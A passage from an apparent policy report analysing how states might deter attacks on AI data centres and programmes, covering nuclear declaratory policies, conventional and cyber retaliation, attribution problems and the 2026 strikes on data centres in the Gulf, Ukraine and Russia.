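President Biden's 2022 review set the goal of moving towards a declaration that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but stopped short of making that declaration. The Arms Control Association notes that it also allowed for using nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, against a non-nuclear strategic attack. The American nuclear employment strategy of 2024, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defines a strategic attack to include a "significant, high-consequence" non-nuclear attack with "strategic-level effect". A campaign against the whole American AI sector would probably meet that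 definition, but the loss of one remote data centre probably would not.

This remains the American position. In March 2026 Colby told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). A separate Pentagon review of nuclear strategy was still under way in October, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

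China, by contrast, pledged in its 2019 defence white paper not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated its no-first-use commitment in an arms control white paper in November 2025, and described the purpose of its arsenal as deterring other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. Both statements appear in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' collection of official statements by the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

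Taken literally, China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first means that the United States could destroy every data centre in China with conventional missiles without provoking a nuclear reply, because any such reply would be a first use. An American president who fully trusted the pledge would have to fear only China's conventional and cyber forces. China would then be less risky to attack than the United States, whose policy leaves open a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

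No American president is likely to trust China's no-first-use pledge that far, because China could abandon it within hours and the United States would learn of the change too late. In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon has judged that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to those of a nuclear strike. The force that controls China's land-based nuclear missiles also has conventional ones, so an attacker trying to suppress Chinese retaliation might destroy nuclear weapons by mistake. American leaders probably see the pledge as reducing the chance of a nuclear reply but not eliminating it, and in the example above a remaining chance of 5% would still deter a campaign against the whole sector.

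Russia gives the most detailed list of conditions. In the policy that it revised in late 2024, it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The previous version, from 2020, had required a threat to the existence of the state. Russia also lists two conditions that might apply to a raid on data centres:

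- an attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces
- reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border.

An ordinary commercial data centre would not meet the first condition, but one that ran part of a nuclear warning or command system might. The American wording also covers attacks on warning and command systems. If armed forces come to rely on the same data centres as AI companies, an attacker may be unable to tell which sites have a nuclear role. The second condition depends on the size of the raid, whatever its target.

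### Attacks that nuclear-armed states did not answer with nuclear weapons

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks deep inside Russia and hit long-range bombers at several airfields. Some of these aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had hit 41, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and damaged about half of those beyond repair. The attack arguably met the condition on infrastructure in Russia's 2024 nuclear policy, but Russia responded with heavy conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. Its land-based missiles and submarines were intact, so it could reasonably decide that the raid had not disrupted its ability to respond. Russia had also refrained from using nuclear weapons in 2024, when Ukrainian troops invaded the Kursk region and held part of it for months.

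Most experts believe Israel has nuclear weapons, although it has never confirmed this. Iran attacked it directly with missiles in April and October 2024. In June 2025, after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in 12 days, killing about 30 people there. One missile wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute of Science, so the case is unusually close to an attack on a research programme. Israel replied each time with conventional weapons. Its defences had stopped most of the missiles, and its air force could hit Iran hard without nuclear weapons.

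Neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so a closer parallel to the United States and China is the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India first bombed what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and three days later hit Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but it retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. Its armed forces also said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, and the defence minister then denied that it had met. In Fearon's terms, announcing the meeting was a bid, though a modest one that Pakistan could easily take back. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

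In these cases, limited conventional attacks on air bases, research laboratories and even nuclear-capable bombers fell below the nuclear threshold. By that standard, a nuclear reply to a missile strike on a single data centre would be very surprising.

These cases are weaker evidence about larger attacks, because the attackers chose what to attack. Governments attack nuclear-armed states when they expect no nuclear reply. They abandon plans that look too dangerous, and those decisions seldom leave a public record. If attackers are good at staying below the nuclear threshold, we would expect every reply to be conventional. Each victim also had strong conventional forces to use instead of nuclear weapons. No country has tried to destroy a whole leading industry on the territory of a nuclear power that it was not already fighting, so the fourth attack in the table has no precedent.

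### Ways to make the threat believed

The simplest way to make a threat believed is to draw a red line, stating which attack will bring which response. But a red line also shows an opponent how close it can safely come, and leaves the state that draws it less room for manoeuvre. Mueller finds many recent examples of American and Russian leaders who did not enforce theirs. In September 2024 Vladimir Putin warned that if the West let Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia, NATO countries would be at war with Russia. Ukraine fired such missiles that November. Russia brought its revised nuclear policy into force the same day, and two days later hit Dnipro with a new nuclear-capable missile that carried no nuclear warhead. For an AI programme, a red line also has to refer to something both sides can observe, such as an explosion at a data centre, rather than a model that performs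 slightly worse than expected.

France is deliberately vague about which interests it would defend with nuclear weapons. "Our red lines are not clear," President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026. "They cannot be." He argued that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and leave adversaries less uncertain. Britain is also deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons, and Russia lists uncertainty among the principles of its nuclear policy. Vagueness spares leaders the embarrassment of failing to enforce a red line. But an attacker that badly wants to strike can take silence as permission, especially if nobody has mentioned that kind of target before. Beijing, for example, has to guess whether Washington regards America's largest training sites as vital.

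Leaders can also commit themselves in public, so that backing down would lose them support at home and respect abroad. In the auction, this adds to *v* and so raises the risk they are willing to run. If leaders on both sides do this, they may run a risk of war that neither would have accepted over the data centres themselves. A commitment can also weaken a threat, as China's no-first-use pledge does. That pledge would be awkward to qualify in a crisis, because if Beijing suddenly announced that it did not cover attacks on AI, other countries would have reason to doubt the rest of it.

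Mueller also mentions placing the assets near civilians, so that an attack would kill many people and escalation would look more likely. Some data centres are already in such places, notably in the suburbs of Washington. But this protection depends on endangering the state's own citizens, and under the laws of war governments should keep military targets away from populated areas where they can. The largest new sites also need cheap land and huge amounts of power, which favours remote areas. American companies have built in rural Texas, and China has encouraged data centres to move to its thinly populated west. An attacker may therefore be able to hit the biggest targets with the fewest deaths.

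The most extreme way to make a threat certain is to take the decision away from people. Mueller cites the "doomsday machine" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, an imaginary device that would retaliate automatically. It would solve the problem of credibility, because no frightened leader could call it off, but a false alarm could start a war. Such a device would be especially unsuited to protecting AI facilities, because it would have to tell sabotage from an accident and a serious attack from a minor one. Governments are moving away from such automation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, the Trump administration promised in a May 2026 report to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for presidential decisions on nuclear use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear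 launch to machines, now or later.

Washington is pursuing a different remedy by threatening a smaller response. The strategy review that Colby and Correll previewed is expected to recommend more limited nuclear options, probably including new short-range, low-yield weapons. Colby wants options that leaders could rationally use and that would not lead to an "inexorable spiral". A president might be more willing to fire one small warhead than to destroy a country, so an attacker would have to take the threat more seriously. But the other side might respond with something larger, and nobody knows how to stop that exchange. Even one small warhead would be an absurd response to a blackout. Limited options might lower the threshold for a believable threat from the campaign towards the attack on a single site, but probably not as far as covert sabotage.

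### Attacks in small steps

An attacker can stay below the threshold by dividing a large attack into small ones. In Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence*, Rob Kittinger of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies imagines China doing this while it is behind in the race to superintelligence. China steals code, launches cyberattacks and intimidates American scientists, and eventually begins to assassinate them. The United States then threatens to use nuclear weapons. China stops just before all-out war, but by then it has crippled the American AI industry and can reach superintelligence first.

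An opinion writer invented this scenario, which assumes that killing some scientists and stealing some code would cripple a very large industry, but its logic does not depend on those details. At each step the victim must decide whether to risk nuclear war over that step alone, because it cannot undo the earlier ones. If a whole programme is worth 2,500 to the victim and the attacker destroys it in 50 equal steps, each step is worth 50. By the formula above, the victim would accept a 20% risk of war to save the whole programme. But because the attacker threatens only one step at a time, the victim would accept only a 0.5% risk at each step.

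The victim could announce that it will treat a series of attacks as one. It would then have to decide which attack completes the series. That attack might be a minor fire or the death of one engineer, and the victim's allies and public would see a government threatening nuclear war over that. The victim would also have to recognise the series, which is difficult when each attack looks like a crime or an equipment failure. Kittinger urges military planners to work out how to detect small attacks that may be parts of a larger one.

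The victim does have some advantages. Small steps take time, which the victim can use to tighten security, move work elsewhere and gather evidence. The attacker also cannot be sure whether the victim judges each attack separately or adds them up. An attack that would have drawn little notice in the first month may cause outrage in the tenth. The victim may not know its own threshold in advance, in which case the attacker cannot learn it by spying. This uncertainty may make an attacker stop sooner than it needs to. But to stop the attacker at the first or second step, the victim needs a response it would be willing to carry out over something that small, which means conventional or cyber force.

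## Conventional retaliation and the data-centre strikes of 2026

A president who would never start a nuclear war over one data centre might still order a missile strike over it. A government can scale conventional retaliation to the attack and stop after one round.

For a small attack, most of the deterrence probably comes from the threat of conventional retaliation. Suppose the attacker sees a 60% chance that the victim will answer a raid on one data centre with missiles, doing 100 units of harm, and a 0.1% chance of a nuclear reply that does 10,000 units. The expected loss is 60 units from conventional retaliation and 10 from nuclear.

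Mueller notes, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders are not always tempted to abandon a threat after an attack, because carrying it out may be in their interest. For example, destroying the launchers that fired on a data centre makes a second salvo less likely. Bombing the attacker's largest port a week later does not protect the victim in this way, so the attacker has more reason to doubt that the victim will do it.

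### What each country could hit

The victim could attack the attacker's military forces, economy or data centres. Losing warships and aircraft would weaken the attacker in any later war, which matters because both countries are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. Attacks on ports, refineries and power stations would affect far more people, but they can also hurt the victim's friends. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian oil refineries caused a severe fuel crisis in Russia. Donald Trump then blamed the attacks for higher world oil prices, according to the Associated Press report *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026).

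American bombers and submarines could hit data centres deep inside China with conventional weapons, whereas China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. In 2023 the Pentagon reported that China might be exploring conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, but the United States could easily mistake one in flight for a nuclear missile. Hu Xijin's proposal to retaliate on American soil would therefore be hard to carry out without cyberattacks, sabotage or nuclear weapons. China could more easily attack American bases and ships in the Pacific, or data centres that American companies use in countries closer to China.

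### Trading a rook for a queen

Retaliation in kind looks proportionate, and a government can easily explain it to its public and allies. But it may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller likens such a state to a chess player who would happily give up a rook to capture a queen, since it would accept losing its own data centres to destroy a rival's more valuable ones.

A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Let *A* be the size of the attacker's AI programme and *B* the size of the victim's. The attack destroys a share *x* of the victim's programme, and the retaliation destroys a share *y* of the attacker's. If the attacker cares only about its position relative to the victim, it gains whenever

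*xB* > *yA*

Suppose the leader's programme has a size of 100 and the laggard's 30. If the laggard attacks and loses its whole programme in return, it still loses less than the leader as long as it destroyed more than 30% of the leader's programme. If the leader attacks and destroys the laggard's whole programme, it still loses more than the laggard if the retaliation destroys more than 30% of its own. Retaliation in kind is therefore much better at deterring the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, retaliation in kind is more useful than Mueller's example suggests. But the laggard would need weapons that could reach the leader's data centres, and China mostly lacks such weapons.

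The calculation changes if the laggard's economy depends on its AI. Suppose losing each unit of AI also does two units of damage to the rest of its economy. The laggard would then lose 90 units in total if its whole programme were destroyed, so it would have to destroy more than 90% of the leader's programme to gain. The Chinese government wants companies to use AI throughout the economy, and the more it succeeds, the more China would lose in an exchange of strikes on data centres. China would also struggle to replace destroyed equipment while export controls limit its access to the best chips.

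If matching damage isn't enough, the victim can threaten something the attacker values more. For China, this might be the fleet it would need to take Taiwan, or the ports through which it imports oil. Mueller warns that such a threat may be less credible if the attacker doubts that the victim is willing to escalate, but it can still deter more. For example, an 80% chance of losing an AI programme worth 30 is an expected loss of 24, while a 30% chance of losing a fleet worth 150 is an expected loss of 45. The threat to the fleet would deter less than the threat to the data centres only if the chance of losing the fleet fell below 16%.

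Threatening to sink China's fleet makes an attack less likely, but it makes a large war more likely if an attack happens anyway. Beijing might accept the loss of some data centres and stop there, but it could hardly let the United States sink much of its navy without responding.

### Conventional forces that can survive a first blow

An attacker might try to destroy the victim's conventional forces before they can retaliate. American power in the western Pacific relies heavily on large air bases and surface ships, which Chinese missiles can now reach. In *The Conventional Balance of Terror*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Andrew Lim and James Fearon argue that the United States needs conventional forces that could absorb a first strike and still hit back, much as its nuclear forces can.

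The inequality from earlier in the report shows what an attacker might gain by striking those forces first. Suppose that an attack on data centres costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of success and a 50% chance of provoking conventional retaliation that would do 100 units of harm. The attack is worthwhile if success would avert a loss of more than 102 units. If the attacker first destroys 60% of the victim's forces, the retaliation can do only 40 units of harm and the threshold falls to 42.

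But an attack on air bases and ships would kill many more people than a raid on data centres. If it raised the chance of retaliation to 90%, the threshold would be 74. If it also created a 1% chance of a nuclear war costing 10,000, the threshold would be 274, well above its original level. Disarming a rival first therefore makes little sense for a government that wants only to damage the rival's AI programme. It makes more sense in a war over Taiwan, in which those forces would be targets anyway.

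Vulnerable forces also tempt commanders to pre-empt. A commander who expects to lose ships and aircraft to the enemy's first salvo has reason to use them before it arrives, and the other side knows this. Submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers based far from the fighting reduce this pressure because their commanders can wait with less risk of losing them. Cheap drones may have the same effect. After more than four years of Russian bombardment, Ukraine could still attack targets hundreds of kilometres inside Russia with drones, and in October 2026 it used them against Russian data centres.

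### Iran's attacks and threats in the Gulf

In March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites Amazon's notice to customers, which described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. In September Amazon concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data they could still reach, and Amazon promised to replace the equipment.

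The United States was already at war with Iran, so it is hard to identify any American attack as punishment for the damage to Amazon. The United States also could not have inflicted an equal loss in kind, because Iran has no AI sector of comparable value.

Iran has since used the threat of further attacks as a deterrent. In October its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The state broadcaster PressTV presented this as a warning against further American aggression in *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026). Rezaei renewed the threat at the end of November, telling CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

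Rezaei also said that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". The March attacks did not cause such a crisis, and most of America's computing power is far out of Iran's reach. A larger attack could still cost American companies and investors a great deal. Because Iran has already hit such sites, Washington has little reason to doubt that it would attack them again. Nobody outside the American government can tell how much this threat has influenced its decisions about Iran.

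The Emirates have responded by making their data centres harder to destroy, which deterrence theory calls denial. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the country was revising its plans for Stargate UAE, a 5-gigawatt AI campus and one of the largest such projects outside the United States (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The campus was to occupy a single site of about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi, and Iran had named it as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan for a network of smaller, hardened sites.

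### Russia and Ukraine attack each other's data centres

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. On 26 September its defence ministry said the data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". If true, this would make them lawful military targets. The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

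Others saw different motives. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* reported. Ukraine's foreign minister accused Russia of trying to cut off the networks that carry air-raid alerts, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*.

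Ukraine called its own attacks retaliation. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 8 October (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) notes that Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure vital to large Russian businesses for months, but that campaign had not previously included their data centres. Ukraine's main target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The table lists some of the main attacks by both sides, including the first reported wave in Kyiv, described in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026).

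| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Russia | Several sites in Kyiv | Internet problems for about 100,000 households | Antoniuk |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, but services ran from backup sites | Meduza |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down, interrupting television broadcasts | Meduza |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Operations halted completely | ABC News, Benson |
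| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site disabled | ABC News, Benson |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Taken completely offline | ABC News, Benson |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Hit; the bank gave little detail | ABC News |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Hit; the company gave little detail | ABC News |
| 19 October | Russia | Datagroup | Destroyed beyond repair | The New Voice of Ukraine |

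Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing, online shopping and AI chatbots, and some courts postponed hearings. The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November most services were working again, but the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

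Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. The company could not recover the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reports that Russian companies began looking for data-centre capacity abroad because customers were already using nearly 90% of the cloud resources available in Russia.

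The attacks also damaged Russia's AI programme, although neither side said this was the aim. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that the Sasovo site reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models. The Sberbank site was to be an AI hub, and *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes it as still under construction. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet-freedom activist, said that the damage put Russia "far behind in the AI race".

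Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expected the strikes to have almost no effect on the worldwide AI race, because Russia was already years behind the United States and China. But he thought Russia would struggle to replace the American-designed chips in Yandex's supercomputers. The sites were also small by the standards of the leading countries. The maker of the Ukrainian drones said the Kaluga site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The planned Emirati campus would use about 80 times as much power.

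### Whether Ukraine's retaliation reduced the attacks

Ukraine's retaliation did not stop Russia from attacking data centres. Eleven days after the first strike on Yandex, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup site that the company said it could never put back into service. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a count by Russian state media from defence ministry reports, gives a total of five for October. That total does not separate attacks before 8 October from later ones, so it cannot be used to judge whether they became less frequent. Russia might also have attacked more often if Ukraine had not retaliated. Even a fall would be hard to interpret, because both sides were also bombing many other targets. On the day of the Kaluga strike, for example, Ukraine also reported hitting a plant that makes missile fuel components.

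In one respect, retaliation in kind should have worked unusually well, because Russia had more to lose from the exchange. Its policy of keeping data at home had concentrated valuable computing inside its borders, whereas Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia knocked out sites in Kyiv office buildings, some of which had backups elsewhere, and in return lost the use of much of its largest technology company's infrastructure.

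Russian leaders may not have expected this. Air defences near the Yandex sites failed for unclear reasons, and the company had not prepared to lose three sites at once. If Russian leaders thought their data centres were safe, the threat of retaliation in kind could not have deterred the September attacks. By October they knew the data centres were vulnerable, but they attacked anyway. Perhaps they still thought the damage to Ukraine was worth the losses, or that stopping under fire would look weak.

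The ongoing war probably weakened deterrence too. Russia and Ukraine had been bombing each other's power stations and refineries for years, so striking a data centre added little to the risk of escalation. An American or Chinese missile attack in peacetime would start a conflict, and the attacker would have to fear how far it might escalate. The 2026 attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether retaliation would deter a first strike between two countries at peace. They are better evidence about a war over Taiwan, in which both sides might well attack data centres and keep doing so after the other retaliated.

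The strikes may also have changed what governments regard as normal. A general who proposes bombing a data centre can now cite several recent examples. If the practice becomes common, an attack may look more like an ordinary act of war. But a victim could cite the same examples to justify responding in kind, so an attacker has more reason to expect retaliation than it did before 2026.

### Data centres on allied soil

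American companies increasingly build data centres abroad, where land, power or money is easier to find. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran's attacks illustrate the risk, since its drones can easily reach Abu Dhabi but not Virginia. An attacker may also hope that the United States will take the loss of a company's building abroad less seriously than an attack at home.

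At least two governments could retaliate, and each might leave it to the other. Stargate UAE, for instance, is a project of the Emirati company G42, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. An attack on it would violate Emirati territory and destroy computing power meant for American firms. The Emirates would have the clearest legal right to respond in self-defence, but they lie within easy range of Iran and have long depended on trade across the Gulf. The United States has far more military power but may see less reason to retaliate.

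Shared responsibility can make retaliation more or less likely, depending on how the governments decide. If the host has a 20% chance of retaliating and the United States has a 30% chance, and they decide independently, there is a 44% chance that at least one will retaliate. But the host may be unwilling to act alone, and the United States may be willing to act only if the host asks. If there is a 50% chance that the host asks, and a 30% chance that the United States then retaliates, the overall chance falls to 15%. An attacker may therefore avoid retaliation by intimidating the host into not asking.

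Defence treaties make a threat to retaliate more credible. An armed attack on a data centre in Japan would fall under Japan's defence treaty with the United States, and an attack on one in Germany would fall under NATO's. But even NATO's treaty requires only "such action as it deems necessary" from each member, so a member could decide that the loss of a data centre does not justify a war. During the Cold War, Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and there is more reason to doubt that a president would risk even Guam over a data centre in Germany.

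The United States had no treaty obligation to fight for the Emirates or Bahrain when Iran attacked them in March. Both hosted American forces, and a 2023 agreement committed Bahrain and the United States to meet at once to decide how to respond to an attack. These ties did not stop Iran from striking, but the United States was already at war with Iran, so Iran had less to fear from provoking it. Russia, by contrast, would have to attack countries it is not at war with, most of them NATO members, to destroy the data Ukraine keeps elsewhere in Europe. Hosting data abroad therefore protects it best when the attacker wants to avoid fighting the host country.

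China has a similar problem with computing power its companies rent in South-East Asia. Its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, so it has made no public commitment to defend those sites. But the United States would have little reason to bomb a data centre in Malaysia, a country it trades with, when it could restrict the supply of chips or press the Malaysian government to cut off the Chinese customers. China could hardly respond to either measure with missile strikes.

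Mueller counts spare capacity in allied countries as a form of resilience, because an attacker would have to hit more places to cripple a programme. But spare capacity abroad also lets an attacker pick the site whose host seems least likely to respond. The United States could reduce this danger by agreeing with each host, before construction starts, on who would respond to an attack and how, and then announcing the agreement. The agreement would help much less if a site stopped working and neither government could prove who was responsible.

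## Cyber retaliation and attacks whose author is uncertain

A cyberattack may leave its victim unsure who was responsible, or even whether it was attacked at all. Cyber operations therefore appeal to a state that wants to slow a rival's AI programme without facing retaliation. They also give the victim a way to retaliate. Deterring attacks with the threat of cyber retaliation is different from deterring cyberattacks, which can involve other kinds of threat. For example, a country with weak cyber capabilities might deter cyberattacks with its missiles. Even if a country could black out its enemy's cities, it might never do so, because it could not tell which enemy had attacked it.

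### Why a cyber threat is hard to believe

A state can test a missile in front of its rivals without making the missile less useful. But according to an article on War on the Rocks, publicly demonstrating a cyber capability may weaken the threat, because the other side can then fix the vulnerability it exploits. A government that keeps its capability secret can only hint at it, and rivals may doubt those hints because a government without the capability could make them too.

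The effects are also hard to predict. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider point out in Good Authority that a state may believe it has a devastating tool and then find that it barely works on the enemy's software. Serious operations usually need months or years of preparation against a particular target, so the victim of a surprise attack may have nothing ready. Even if the victim prepared an attack last year, the enemy may since have replaced the targeted system for ordinary reasons.

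The damage from cyberattacks is often temporary too. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours. Johansmeyer (2025) compares several blackouts and finds that those caused by cyberattacks have been milder and easier to fix than people feared. By contrast, the Yandex data centres that Ukrainian drones hit may need months of repairs.

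These doubts multiply, which lowers the attacker's expected loss. If there is an 80% chance that the victim tries a cyber reply and a 40% chance that it works, and a working reply does 20 units of harm, the expected loss is 6.4 units. In the earlier example of a raid on one data centre, a 60% chance of a missile reply that does 100 units of harm gives an expected loss of 60.

### What a cyber threat can still do

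Cyber retaliation has a large advantage over missiles because leaders are more likely to use it. It costs little, probably kills nobody, and leaves room to avoid further escalation. A survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that Americans tend to think a cyberattack warrants a cyberattack in return, but not a conventional military one.

Cyber retaliation gives China a way to reach the American mainland, which few of its conventional weapons can hit. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* quotes Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who argue that American dependence on computer networks should probably deter Washington from starting a large cyber war, because retaliation could hurt the United States more than its opponent.

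Rivals sometimes learn of such a capability by finding it in their own networks. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications providers. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and the agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denied the accusation. The report made a Chinese threat easier to believe, but companies could also use it to find and remove the hackers' access.

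A cyber option can weaken deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that a defender always benefits from gaining a weapon more destructive than any it already had, but that gaining a milder one can leave it worse off. One likely reason is that the defender may use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used a harsher one. Suppose a defender has a 30% chance of answering a raid with missiles that do 100 units of harm. Given a cyber option that does 10 units, it might fire missiles only 10% of the time and use the cyber option 60% of the time. The attacker's expected loss falls from 30 to 16, although it is more likely to face some reply. For sabotage that would never have led to missiles, a 60% chance of the same cyber reply raises the expected loss from 0 to 6.

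Cyber retaliation is most useful against attacks too small to justify firing missiles. It is riskier when the target is military, because an intrusion that reached nuclear command systems could lead to deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation. Schneider's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) describes these three routes to escalation.

### Attackers who expect to stay hidden

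Since 2011 the United States has reserved the right to answer a cyberattack by any necessary means, including military force. An attacker that expects to stay hidden can discount this threat even if it does not doubt American power.

In the inequality *pV* > *c* + *qR*, the chance of retaliation *q* is the product of three chances: that the victim notices the attack, that it identifies the attacker, and that it then decides to respond. If these are 50%, 50% and 40%, *q* is 10%. If the same attacker launched an open missile strike, the first two would be close to 100% and *q* would be about 40%. Secrecy therefore cuts the expected loss from retaliation by about three quarters, whether the retaliation is nuclear, conventional or cyber.

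Sabotage of an AI programme is unusually easy to hide, because developers may blame a disappointing model on their own mistakes. A state that wants only to delay its rival also has no need to make demands, whereas hackers who want a concession have to say what it is, which suggests who they are. But few governments would gain much from delaying the leading American laboratories, so suspicion would fall on China even without technical evidence.

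However, attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also achieve less, as Mueller points out in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. The table compares an open attack that would remove the whole danger with a hidden one that would remove only 5% of it, perhaps by delaying the rival for a month or two. The direct cost is 1 and *R* is 100 in both cases, and the other figures are invented.

| | Open attack | Hidden attack |
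|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the danger removed | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of retaliation (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Pays if *V* exceeds | 102 | 240 |

The hidden attack carries a tenth of the open attack's risk but is still the worse choice, because it removes so little of the danger. It becomes worthwhile at a lower *V* than the open attack only if it removes more than about 12% of the danger. Mueller's argument is therefore strongest when a programme has backups and spare computing power, and weakest when a short delay would decide the race. A government that believed its rival was weeks from an intelligence explosion might value a month's delay almost as much as a permanent halt.

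Attribution becomes harder still when several countries might be responsible. Baliga and his co-authors find that when one state becomes more aggressive, the others are less likely to be blamed for their own attacks. Suppose that American investigators find traces that would appear 60% of the time if China were the attacker and 20% of the time if Russia were. If the two countries are equally likely to attack, there is a 75% chance that China did it. If Russia starts attacking three times as often as China, the same traces imply only a 50% chance. A president who would retaliate only if the chance were at least 60% would no longer retaliate against China, so China has more reason to attack. The model therefore counts against focusing deterrence on one or two main rivals, because attacks by those rivals are harder to attribute when other countries are left undeterred.

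States can also disguise their attacks as the work of another state. American officials concluded that Russian military intelligence had attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and tried to make North Korea look guilty. In the model, aggressive states are the most likely to be mimicked. A third country that wanted to damage American AI or start a crisis between Washington and Beijing would have reason to imitate China.

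Honest mistakes in attribution can be just as dangerous. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, its investigators linked Iraq to a series of intrusions into military networks. According to Baliga and colleagues, Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to originate. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had in fact carried out the intrusions.

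### Restraint when the attacker is known

Even a victim that is sure who attacked it may not retaliate. Kreps and Schneider tested whether Americans would support retaliation for a cyberattack as readily as for a physical attack that did the same damage. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, ahead of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Each person read about an attack on critical American infrastructure, which varied in its means (a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear weapon) and in the severity of its consequences.

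When the attack killed thousands of Americans, the share willing to retaliate with airstrikes was:

- 42% after a cyberattack
- 55% after a conventional attack
- 62% after a nuclear attack.

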